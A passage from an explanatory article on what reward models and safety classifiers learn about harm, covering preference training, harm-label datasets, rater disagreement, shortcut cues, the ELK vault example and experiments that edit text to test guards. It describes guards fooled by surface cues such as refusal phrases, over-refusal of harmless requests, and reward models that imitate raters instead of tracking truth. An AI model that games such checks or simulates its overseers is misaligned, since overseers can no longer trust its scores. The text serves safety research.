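# What harm reward models and safety classifiers represent internally

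## How harm labels become scores, and what a score could stand for

A reward model is a language model with a numerical output, which developers train to score preferred replies above rejected ones. They then use it to train a chatbot. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A safety classifier, or guard, labels a user's request or a chatbot's reply as harmful or harmless, usually while the chatbot is in use, so that the operator can block what it flags. Both learn from labels that people or other AI models assign after reading a text.

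Reward models and safety classifiers have no access to what a reply leads to. Harm is what a reply would cause or help cause, however anyone rates it. A label records rated harm, which is a human or AI rater's judgement of the text. Harm and rated harm usually agree, and both tend to correlate with surface cues. These are features of the text, such as a word, a stock phrase or its length, that can change while the harm stays the same. A high harm score could therefore stand for harm, the likely rating, or a cue that accompanied the label in training. How well an experiment can distinguish these depends a good deal on how the score was produced.

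### From comparisons to a number

Reward models learn from comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a reply the rater chose and a reply the rater rejected. The rater may be a person or, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, a carefully prompted language model. HH-RLHF, a widely used public collection, separates comparisons about helpfulness from those about harmlessness. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained separate models on the two parts, and the models trained only on harmlessness comparisons tended to favour refusals.

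To build the model, a developer takes a pretrained language model and attaches a small linear layer, the scoring head. The network computes activations, which are long lists of numbers, at each token (a word or piece of a word). The head takes the activations at the last token only, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, so information about a reply can affect the score only through this sum. Nadaf (2026) writes the score as $r = w_r^\top h + b$ in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models. Here $h$ is the final activations, $w_r$ is the weights and $b$ is a constant.

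The usual training rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ makes the probability depend on the gap between two scores and on nothing else:

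$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \sigma(r_c - r_r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

Here $r_c$ is the score of the chosen reply and $r_r$ is the score of the rejected one. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability, $\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, and training adjusts the network and the head to reduce the average loss.

If the chosen reply scores 2 points above the rejected one, the implied probability is $e^{2}/(e^{2}+1)$, or about 7.39/8.39 = 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the model is confidently wrong about the rater's choice and scores the rejected reply 2 points higher, the probability falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13.

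The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores, so adding the same constant to every score would leave the loss unchanged. The constant could even differ from prompt to prompt, because the two replies share a prompt. A score of −4 therefore does not mean "harmful" by itself, and the loss does not ensure that scores are comparable across prompts.

The gap also measures how predictable the raters' verdict is, which may have little to do with how much damage a reply could do. If 88 of 100 raters would choose reply A over reply B, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 2. If only 60 would, the best gap is about 0.4. A perfectly fitted reward model would therefore show a wider gap against a crude insult that nearly every rater rejects than against a medical answer with a dangerous dose that only six in ten catch.

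### Labelled requests and replies

Safety classifiers learn from simpler labels. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe how they trained Meta's classifier. They took opening messages from an Anthropic data set on harmlessness and had an in-house Llama model write replies, some cooperating and some refusing. Their own red team, staff who specialise in making AI systems misbehave, then marked each request and each reply as safe or unsafe and named the category of violation. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs of requests and replies. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to read a set of guidelines and a conversation, and to write "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. The probability of that first word is the score.

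Llama Guard learns to predict whether text breaks the rules given in its input, which can differ from whether the text is harmful. For some training examples, Inan and colleagues removed the violated categories from the guidelines and changed the label to "safe", although the text and any harm it could do stayed the same. Under Llama Guard's self-harm guideline, a reply to someone who voices an intent to hurt themselves is inappropriate unless it links to health resources, even if the reply is entirely supportive.

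Later guards use far more data, and AI models do much of the labelling. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples. Several Qwen models voted on the labels for unlabelled samples, with a small hand-labelled set as a reference. The team also found that a guard's threshold depends partly on the proportions of safe and unsafe samples in its training data. Compared with an even balance, doubling the share of safe samples made the trained guard pass some borderline texts that it would otherwise have flagged.

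### Where the three readings come apart

The readings predict similar scores for most texts, because harm, rated harm and the familiar cues usually occur together. Texts where they don't can help show which reading is right. The table gives the harm score that each reading predicts for three such cases. For a reward model, the signs are reversed because it gives low scores to bad replies.

| Text | If the score stands for harm | If it stands for rated harm | If it stands for a surface cue |
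|---|---|---|---|
| A reply whose danger raters miss, such as a wrong dose in a confident medical answer | High | Low | Low, unless the reply happens to contain the cue |
| An alarming but harmless text, such as a question about how to kill a Python process | Low | Low, if raters read with care | High, if the cue is the alarming word |
| A harmful reply that contains a refusal phrase | High | High, if raters read past the phrase | Low, if the cue is the refusal phrase |

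The Python example comes from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), a set of moderation tools from the Allen Institute for AI. Killing a Python process means stopping a running computer program. A chatbot that declines to answer because of the word "kill" is over-refusing, which means treating a harmless request as harmful.

Only the medical case separates harm from rated harm, and it is hard to construct because someone has to know the truth that the raters miss. The other two cases separate surface cues from both harm and ratings, but only if the raters are careful, and they may not be. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. If raters respond to a cue, a model that relies on that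 cue predicts their ratings correctly, so comparing its scores with the original labels will not reveal this reliance. In that case, an experimenter who edits a text needs new ratings of the edited version.

A shortcut is a cue that a model relies on because it predicted the label in training. Training minimises an average loss over the whole data set, so a feature common among the better replies can gain weight everywhere. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives polite tone and a high level of detail as examples, and notes that a Bradley–Terry model may reward them even on samples where they are irrelevant. If all the rejected replies are obviously bad, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the model may learn coarse preferences about refusal or format but not subtler matters such as truthfulness.

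What a score stands for can also vary by topic within a single model. The score might track harm closely on weapons questions, where the training data were rich and varied, but reflect vocabulary on a topic with little training data.

### An empty cell

Good accuracy does not show what a guard model's score stands for. Suppose a developer trains a guard model on 1,000 replies and sorts the replies by whether they are harmful and whether they contain a stock refusal phrase, such as an apology for being unable to help.

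| | No refusal phrase | Refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 400 | 0 |
| Harmless | 250 | 350 |

A rule that flags every harmful reply gets all 1,000 examples right, and so does a rule that flags only harmful replies without a refusal phrase. The two rules disagree on harmful replies that contain a refusal phrase. The training set has none of these, so neither the labels nor the loss favors the rule that tracks harm. Which of the two a network learns depends on which is easier for it to learn.

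Testing on held-back data does not help if the developer picks the test examples at random from the same pool, as Inan and colleagues did with a quarter of theirs, because the test set will lack the same kinds of examples. Even if ten harmful replies with a refusal phrase turn up in the pool, the rule that lets them through still scores 1,000 out of 1,010, or 99.0%, and a developer could easily blame the ten errors on careless labelling.

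If the 250 harmless replies without the phrase are also missing, an even cruder rule fits the data perfectly, which is to flag every reply that lacks a refusal phrase, regardless of harm. Collecting one refusal and one cooperative answer for each dangerous request tends to produce this gap. The Llama Guard data probably had some protection, because the red team marked just over half of the requests as safe, and ordinary answers to safe requests are harmless and contain no refusal phrase. The same risk applies to reward models. If the chosen reply always refuses and the rejected one always complies, a preference for refusal phrases fits every comparison. Counting the replies in each cell shows whether a real training set has such a gap.

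Rao and colleagues designed their data to address part of this problem. They separately label the harmfulness of the request, the harmfulness of the reply and whether the reply refuses, and they pair their synthetic requests with both refusals and compliances. After an early classifier did poorly on certain kinds of reply, mostly compliant answers with caveats or warnings, they had GPT-4 write more like them. Most of those extra replies answer harmless requests, though, so they add more to the harmless row of the table than to the harmful one.

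Their tests also give a sense of how well a detector can score by relying on a cue. On replies to alarming but mostly harmless requests and their harmful counterparts, a plain list of refusal keywords reached an F1 score of 71.0 at spotting refusals. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases that get flagged, and its maximum is 100.) An existing model trained for this task reached 74.3, and GPT-4 reached 98.1. A detector can therefore get a decent benchmark result by relying on keywords, although the similar scores don't prove that the trained model does so.

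Developers can also discourage shortcuts through their choice of training requests. The Qwen team generated pairs of safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, such as a request to make a cake and a request to make a bomb. This keeps the guard from treating the word "make" as a sign of danger, but "bomb" still predicts the unsafe label perfectly. The same pipeline also tells the generating model to include category keywords in its requests, which could strengthen that link. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) goes further by using harmless training prompts that resemble a harmful category in topic, vocabulary or form and differ only in intent. A word like "bomb" then appears in both harmful and harmless prompts, so it stops predicting the label.

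### Translating the facts or simulating the rater

Filling cells can remove a surface cue, but it doesn't separate harm from rated harm, because raters supply the labels in every cell. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain this problem most clearly in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI has a predictor, which forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and a reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter by watching videos and answering the questions themselves, using cases simple enough that they can be sure of the answers.

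Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, and the predictor models the swap correctly. What Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms, so it answers that the diamond is gone. Their human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video, and answers that the diamond is there. Both reporters give the same answers and have identical loss on training cases that people judge correctly. If people mislabel any training cases, the human simulator does better because it reproduces their mistakes.

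The Bradley–Terry loss gives a rough measure of that advantage. Suppose two reward models always score the reply they prefer 2 points above the other, and raters make the same predictable mistake in 2 comparisons out of 100. A model that predicts ratings has an average loss of about 0.127. A model that tracks harm has a high loss on the two mistaken comparisons, which raises its average to about 0.167, nearly a third more. Random mistakes don't create this difference, because neither model can predict them.

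Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to fix the problem with better labels. One is to have the person who planned the trick label the video, since that person knows what really happened. But a reporter could still succeed by simulating the best inference that any human could make from the video. If the labellers have AI assistance, the reporter has to simulate a more capable human, but the same strategy still works. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later scheme that rewards reporters whose answers respond more strongly to the predictor's internal state. A reporter could satisfy it by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that fit the video.

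In a reward model, the pretrained network roughly corresponds to the predictor and the scoring head to the reporter. A score that stands for rated harm corresponds to the human simulator's answer. But the vault argument concerns the worst case, so its counterexamples need only be possible, and it doesn't estimate how often present-day reward models simulate their raters. It also assumes that the predictor represents the swap. A language model may lack the information that a dose is dangerous, and then it will give the medical answer a low harm score without simulating anybody. An experimenter therefore has to establish that the information was somewhere in the network before treating such a failure as evidence of rater simulation.

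Researchers on harm have an easier task in one respect than Christiano and colleagues, who worry most about situations that no available expert understands. A pharmacist can check a dose that ordinary raters would accept, so someone can build the decisive test cases.

### Present, used, or a concept

Saying that a model "represents harm" can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that information about harm is present in its activations, that the model uses this information to compute its output, or that it has a concept of harm.

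Presence is the weakest. Yetman (2025), in the philosophical paper *Representation in large language models*, defines it through mutual information, meaning that an internal state carries information about a feature if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property. Information in this sense is common, and a system need not use it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) observes, but nobody supposes that the tree uses it. For language models, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites earlier work in which probes recovered linguistic properties that the model's task had not required. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still advises care about what to conclude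 from the mere presence of information.

The guard in the invented example shows how a model can contain information about harm without always using it. If the guard flags only replies that are harmful and lack a refusal phrase, its activations must carry information about harm, and a probe may read that information very well. When a harmful reply contains a refusal phrase, the information may still be there, but the guard outputs "harmless". Worse, if the researcher trains the probe on the same lopsided 1,000 replies, the probe could learn either of the same two rules as the guard.

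To show that a model uses certain information when it scores a text, researchers need to intervene on the model. They can switch off chosen parts of the network (ablation), add a direction to the activations while leaving the text unchanged (steering), or copy activations from another text (patching), and see whether the score changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes four checks, done in sequence, for linguistic information, and they are fairly easy to apply to harm. The information has to be present at the start. Removing it should make the model's output worse, and by more than removing the same amount of random information does. Putting it back should bring performance close to its original level.

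The comparison with random removal is needed because damaging a network usually makes it worse at something. Even with this comparison, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) warns that removing the parts that carry one property may also remove other information.

A reward model's score is a sum, so one can calculate exactly how much each component adds to it. Nadaf compared these contributions with the effects of swapping components between preferred and rejected replies, on about 695 comparisons in each of two open reward models. The contributions did not predict the effects, with a rank correlation of −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, so calculating them could not replace swapping the components.

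An intervention that changes a model's harm score may not show what the score depends on. Researchers usually choose what to ablate by contrasting texts that raters called harmful with texts they passed. If the ablation changes the score, the model uses something that differs between the two groups. That could be harm itself, the raters' judgment of harm, or a surface cue. Researchers can tell which only by testing texts in which these don't occur together.

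The claim about concepts requires more evidence, and there is less agreement on what would settle it. Yetman gives conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour that concerns the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates by it, but not when someone only uses it to mop up milk. Robustness is the demanding condition. A state would not qualify as representing harm if it drove the harm score for one style of request but became inactive when the same aim was expressed in different vocabulary.

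Yetman deliberately leaves open whether representations of this kind amount to concepts, and whether they concern the world or only features of text. The second question also applies to harm, since a state could meet all the conditions while representing rated harm rather than harm itself. A single probe or ablation can't provide enough evidence for a concept of harm, because that evidence would have to come from a wide range of cases, including new languages, unfamiliar dangers, and harms that can only be inferred from what the reply states.

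## What the labels record: instructions, raters and disagreement

A rater's verdict depends on the question asked. Raters for four public harm datasets answered quite different questions, and in some cases the rater was an AI model instead of a person.

### Four versions of the question

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "harmful" meant when labelling the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. Each worker chatted with a language model and tried to make it say obnoxious, offensive or harmful things. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which continued the conversation. The researchers dropped comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest preference, and weighted the rest equally. The resulting label records only which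 of the two replies the worker judged more harmful. If both would help a burglar, the other one still becomes the "chosen" reply, which a reward model is trained to score higher.

In a later message to some of their regular workers, Bai and colleagues suggested treating factual errors about important matters as harmful, at least when they were stated confidently. A worker following this advice would count a confidently stated wrong medical dose as harmful if they noticed the error. But the researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and they found that workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

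At the other extreme, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) defines "unsafe" to cover physical, psychological, social, economic and political harm, and lists 19 categories, from violence to copyright. A request and its reply count as safe only if the pair poses no risk in any category. Raters also graded the severity of unsafe pairs by how far the damage would spread and who would have to deal with it. Severe harm, for example, would need national or international resources. This came closer to asking about consequences than anything the other three teams did, although the raters had to imagine those consequences. The definition also reflects particular norms. One example of an unsafe reply is a plain list of swear words, and "discussing private reactionary topics" is listed as a minor harm to national security.

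GPT-4 proposed labels for each pair in PKU-SafeRLHF and explained them. The raters then made their own judgements with GPT-4's labels and explanations in front of them.

For WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues used people mainly for the test set. GPT-4 checked the labels on the synthetic training examples, and OpenAI's moderation tool labelled the requests taken from real users. The test set's raters received a list of types of harmful content, such as hateful language, fraud, misinformation and private information, plus anything else "harmful by common sense". They had to decide whether a text was harmful and "thus" something an AI model should not answer or provide. In the part of their published GPT-4 prompt that covers requests, Rao and colleagues ask whether the request should be answered "according to reasonable AI assistant policies", without mentioning harm.

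*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset labeled by 12 raters, with at least three ratings per item. The raters judged whether a text was "toxic" using cues including the writer's intent, an implicit tone, and whether the text made them uncomfortable. They could mark doubtful cases "Needs Caution", and the researchers converted all of these to "safe" for training. Converting them to "unsafe" instead would produce a stricter guard from the same ratings, but the researchers left that for future work.

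The raters for Aegis 2.0 judged whole conversations, so an unsafe verdict could refer to the request, the reply or both. If most raters found a conversation unsafe, three language models voted on whether the reply itself was harmful. People therefore never rated the replies separately in these conversations, which are the ones that matter most for a guard model.

### Manner and usefulness

These instructions make some surface cues part of the rating. A rater who marks a text as toxic partly because it feels uncomfortable is following the guidance for Aegis 2.0. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a similar instruction for an AI judge of harmlessness, which has to consider whether a reply gives sensitive or consequential advice "without modesty or care". Under that wording, a reply that gives a wrong drug dose could pass if it adds a humble disclaimer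 but fail if it states the same dose bluntly.

Ratings can also overstate harm. Ji and colleagues point out that instructions for a weapon become less safe as they become more accurate and informative. Instructions that could not work should therefore do less damage, but a rater who isn't a chemist can't tell them from instructions that could. Ghosh and colleagues did not check whether the replies they generated for Aegis 2.0 were coherent, since they mainly wanted a balance of safe and unsafe replies, so some replies labelled unsafe may be too muddled to help anyone do harm.

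Ji and colleagues told their raters to treat safety as independent of correctness. A rater could reasonably conclude that a wrong dose makes a medical reply unhelpful but not unsafe. Bai and colleagues gave some of their workers the opposite advice.

### Shared sources

The four datasets are not fully independent. GPT-4 helped to label both PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues chose the three voting models and their prompts by how well the resulting verdicts correlated with those of WildGuard, the guard trained on WildGuardMix. GPT-4's judgements may therefore have indirectly influenced some of the Aegis labels. Guards trained on these datasets could agree that a reply is harmful because it is harmful or because GPT-4 tends to call such replies harmful.

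Comparisons between guards suggest that the source of the labels matters. Rao and colleagues tested several guards on replies from their own dataset and from other teams' datasets. One guard, BeaverDam, was trained only on BeaverTails, an earlier dataset that Ji and colleagues call a sibling project. The SafeRLHF test set shares its requests with BeaverTails. The table gives F1 scores for detecting harmful replies.

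| Guard | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverDam | 89.9 | 72.1 | 63.4 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 64.2 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4 | 83.0 | 67.9 | 77.3 |

BeaverDam beat every other tool, including GPT-4, on the first two sets but fell well behind on the third. One would expect this result from a guard that had learned one team's ratings, but also from one that performs best on familiar texts, because the requests and the style of the replies changed along with the raters. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to relabel the same replies under each team's instructions.

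### How far raters agree

Raters often disagree even within one dataset. On about 320 comparisons from HH-RLHF, which mixed helpfulness and harmlessness, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers chose the same reply about 63% of the time. Random choices would match 50% of the time, so agreement was 13 percentage points above chance out of a possible 50, or 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

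Rao and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, which similarly corrects for chance agreement among several raters. It was 0.55 for whether a request was harmful, 0.50 for whether a reply was harmful and 0.72 for whether a reply was a refusal. In a check on 500 training items, GPT-4's labels matched the majority of human raters on 95% of items for refusal but only 82% for harm in replies. Refusal labels are thus more consistent than harm labels, and a model trained on noisy harm labels might well learn refusal more easily than harm.

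How each team chose its raters affects these figures. Rao and colleagues admitted only people who agreed with the researchers on at least 80% of a screening task. Bai and colleagues picked their regular workers for the quality and variety of their conversations, because they assumed that good writers would also be good judges. Ji and colleagues report that crowdworkers on PKU-SafeRLHF agreed with researchers 83.8% of the time. Advice from GPT-4 may have made the two groups' labels more similar. The 74% that Ghosh and colleagues report for Aegis 2.0 includes agreement by chance.

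Raters sometimes disagree because they are careless, and sometimes because they differ in background or beliefs. Aroyo and colleagues (2023) built the DICES dataset to keep the second kind of disagreement visible. In one part, more than 100 people in the United States rated each of 350 chatbot conversations, and the dataset keeps the individual ratings with each rater's gender, age and ethnicity. Sap and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, also asked raters about their beliefs. Conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. They also found that a popular toxicity detector's scores reflected only some of the raters' outlooks.

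Taking a majority vote reduces errors from carelessness, but it can make harms that few raters recognise even more likely to be missed. Of the 115 general crowdworkers who answered Bai and colleagues' survey, 94 were white and 10 were Black. If only the ten Black respondents recognised a coded insult, a single rater drawn at random would catch it about 9% of the time, and a majority of three only about 2%. Nearly every panel would label the insult "harmless", so the label would look more reliable, but the insult would do as much harm as before.

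### SEAL: relating the reward to features of the text

HH-RLHF does not define harm, which leaves open which features of a reply a model trained on it rewards. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure this and applies it to two small open reward models from the OpenAssistant project. Both were trained on datasets for summarising, answering questions and following instructions. The second was also trained on HH-RLHF, so comparing the two gives an idea of what HH-RLHF added.

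The researchers first had a version of GPT-4 tag every text in the 160,800 comparisons for 19 features. Two were target features, meaning values that the training should instil: helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were spoiler features, which a model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted a regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to the reward when the others stay the same:

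$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward for text $t$, and $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. The constant $\alpha_i$ accounts for whatever the two replies to prompt $i$ have in common, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the feature imprint, which is how many points the reward rises when the feature is present.

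Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The negative value means that, before training, texts tagged as harmless scored lower than others. If the Bradley–Terry formula applies to these scores, a reply that differs from its rival only in being harmless would win with a probability of 0.89 after training, and one that differs only in being eloquent with a probability of 0.69. The spoiler features also include refusal, which the model rewards separately, so the harmlessness imprint is not simply a preference for refusals that GPT-4 recognised.

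This is evidence against a crude surface-cue reading, but the regression can only control for features that someone tagged. If harmless replies also share an untagged cue, the harmlessness coefficient will include that cue's effect. Revel and colleagues say that their method does not find spoiler features systematically, and that some tags changed when a different language model did the tagging. The results cover all of HH-RLHF, with no separate figures for the harmlessness half.

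The researchers also used a model to rewrite 1% of the comparisons in a different style while keeping the meaning. They analyzed only texts whose helpfulness and harmlessness tags stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell by 3 percentage points, to 71%. When the chosen reply became less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would switch to the reply people had rejected rose by 13%. Tone therefore affected the score somewhat, but nobody collected new human ratings of the rewritten texts, so people might have changed their choices too.

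### Where the reward model and the rater disagree

After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model still scored the human's rejected reply higher than the chosen one in 26% of comparisons. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance. They sorted the comparisons by whether each model agreed with the human and checked how often GPT-4's tags favoured the human's choice.

| Reward model's agreement with the human | Share of comparisons | GPT-4 sided with the human |
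|---|---|---|
| Agreed before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Agreed only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Never agreed | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4's tags favoured neither reply in 73% of all comparisons. The percentages in the last column are too high to be shares of all comparisons, so they must refer to the other 27%.

Where the reward model persistently disagreed with the human, GPT-4 usually did too. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models share an understanding of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes departs from the human labels. But a model that predicts the typical rating would also disagree with a worker who clicked the wrong button or held an unusual view, and the low agreement on HH-RLHF suggests that there are many such labels. When the researchers read the comparisons themselves, they often found the two replies indistinguishable.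 Both models could also be responding to the same spoiler feature, so their agreement doesn't establish that they saw real harm the rater missed.

New ratings of the disputed comparisons would help explain the disagreement. If most new raters agreed with the reward model, the original labels were probably noise, and the model had learned the typical verdict despite them. If most agreed with the original rater, the model's scores would be departing from rated harm, and further tests would be needed to tell whether they track harm itself or a cue.

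### Ratings as the ground truth

SEAL compares the reward with GPT-4's ratings and with human ratings. Accuracy tests for guards also use ratings as the standard, and most experiments on a model's internals start from texts that a rater has sorted into harmful and harmless. Such tests can separate surface cues from rated harm if the cue varies while the rating stays the same, but they cannot show that a model tracks harm rather than ratings. Similarly, the labels in the vault example could not be used to distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

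More careful labelling does not by itself solve this problem. Rao and colleagues inspected the test items on which GPT-4 disagreed with the human majority. Ji and colleagues put their labels through three rounds of checks, the last requiring more than 85% consistency with the researchers' standards. These checks catch careless errors, but they replace one person's interpretation of the text with another's. They support treating the labels as a record of harm only if the checker knows something about the world that the first rater didn't.

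Ji and colleagues asked raters to look up some facts, but under their handbook, a question counts as unmarkable if it needs expert knowledge of coding, finance, computer science or physics. This rule is sensible for getting consistent labels, but it also removes many cases like the medical dose, in which an expert would see a danger that an ordinary rater would miss.

A model can also score higher than individual raters even if it has learned only to predict ratings. Bai and colleagues report that their reward model scored 86% on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while people averaged 75% in another team's test. Averaging could explain part of that gap. If each rater makes different random mistakes, a model that learns the typical verdict will make fewer mistakes than any one of them.

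The closest thing to an exception comes from the same set of comparisons. Researchers at Anthropic wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other is long and fluent but contains errors, such as giving the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win, instead of 538. The researchers planted these errors, so the correct label doesn't depend on a rater's impression. The reward model strongly preferred the answer with the errors. All three comparisons that it got confidently wrong paired an honest but unhelpful answer with a polished but misleading one.

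This is evidence that the score didn't track the truth, at least in these cases. It is consistent with the reward model predicting what an unwary rater would like, and Bai and colleagues' remark about dead links suggests that their raters were sometimes unwary. But they don't report how crowdworkers rated this pair, and the reward model may not have known how many electors there are. It had also trained only on replies written by models, so a human-written reply was unfamiliar. And the example is about honesty, and the false statement in it does no obvious damage.

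None of the four datasets pairs an ordinary rater's verdict with an independent check of what the reply would cause, so none can be used to distinguish actual harm from what raters judge harmful. Code might be the easiest place to start, because an experimenter can run a program on an isolated machine and see whether it deletes files, regardless of how a rater judged it.

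## Changing the text and watching the score

SEAL's regression compared replies that differed in many ways, including some that SEAL hadn't tagged. Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by editing a text. If they change one feature, keep the harm the same and the score changes, then the score depends on that feature.

### What a controlled edit can show

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, describe the method for guards that approve or block an AI agent's next action, such as sending an email. They distinguish three claims: that a cue predicts the labels, that a guard's verdicts correlate with the cue, and that changing the cue changes the verdicts. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next.

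Their main example is a tag that marks text from an outside source in one set of test records. The tag appears with all 352 unsafe actions and 321 of the 868 safe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model that the researchers prompted to act as a guard, blocked safe actions with the tag 74 percentage points more often than safe actions without it. This could be a shortcut, but it could also be sensible, because attacks on agents often arrive in outside text.

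To find out more, the researchers edited the records of 64 actions, half of them safe. One edit reworded the tag and another replaced the names of the agent's tools with meaningless ones. A placebo edit changed only the spacing of the record. Haiku can give different answers to the same input, so they ran each version three times, mixing the order, and estimated the average change in the probability of blocking:

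$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[P(\text{block} \mid \text{edited } x_i) - P(\text{block} \mid \text{original } x_i)\right]$$

Rewording the tag lowered Haiku's blocking rate by 8.3 points and renaming the tools raised it by 11.5. Both effects remained after the researchers subtracted the placebo's effect. Haiku still blocked every unsafe action, so the changes came entirely from the 32 safe ones, where blocking fell by about 17 points and rose by about 23. The same two edits changed blocking by 0 and 1 points in GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, so a shortcut in one guard may be absent from another.

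The edits may also have changed the meaning. The new tag marked the text more explicitly as untrusted, which could be a legitimate reason for a guard's score to change. No independent raters were asked whether the edited records were equivalent to the originals. This problem affects nearly every experiment of this kind.

A changed score also doesn't show what a model represents internally, since a guard model can carry information about harm without always using it. An unchanged verdict is weak evidence too, because the score may have moved without crossing the threshold, or the text may contain a second cue with the same effect as the one the experimenter removed.

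### Scoring every one-token reply

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) replaced the entire reply. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 per model. The scores are comparable because the answers share a prompt. However, the answers differ in meaning, so the experiment surveys which words a reward model scores high or low and is not a controlled edit.

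Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. This held in eight of the ten models for the "greatest" prompt, and in five after the researchers controlled for how positive each word is. Nothing ties this preference to harm in particular, and the researchers suspect that it comes from the pretrained language models that the reward models are built on.

The wording of the question also mattered. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever, scores in nine of the ten models were more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed in five. Christian and colleagues worry that reward models may be too insensitive to differences among bad replies, possibly because raters usually choose the better reply rather than the worse one. Bai and colleagues' harmlessness raters picked the more harmful reply, so testing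 models trained only on those raters' choices could help check this explanation.

The findings on identity groups relate more directly to harm. In one 2-billion-parameter model, the lowest-scoring answers were mostly slurs and words for violence, but also included "blacks". A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer put "homosexuals" near the very bottom, among fragments of computer code. The human baseline came from a website where visitors rank pairs of things taken from Wikipedia. Of more than 7,000 items, the visitors placed "Black people" around 203rd, while the average rank across the reward models was 6,591st. The visitors aren't a representative sample, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to sampling.

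Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training is one cause. If identity terms appear mostly in replies that raters rejected, a reward model can learn to give the terms themselves low scores. Researchers had earlier found the same fault in hate-speech classifiers, which flagged harmless sentences containing words such as "Muslim". But Christian and colleagues did not count the terms in the training data or compare models with and without harmlessness training. They also found that reward models built on the same pretrained model ranked words more similarly than those built on different ones, so some of the bias could come from the pretrained model.

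In a search for two- or three-token answers that the 2-billion-parameter model scores low, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" prompt. It would be a hateful answer to the "worst" prompt, so a low score there fits all three readings. A low score for the "greatest" prompt is harder to explain by harm, and suggests that the word itself lowers the score. However, raters might dislike a bare group name as an answer to either question, and the search results also contained fragments of code.

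### Length, confidence and agreement with the user

The best evidence on style comes from questions with a known answer, so it is about reward in general. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, mostly on mathematics and general knowledge. For each bias, they also tried or considered a simple repair: removing one direction from the model's activations.

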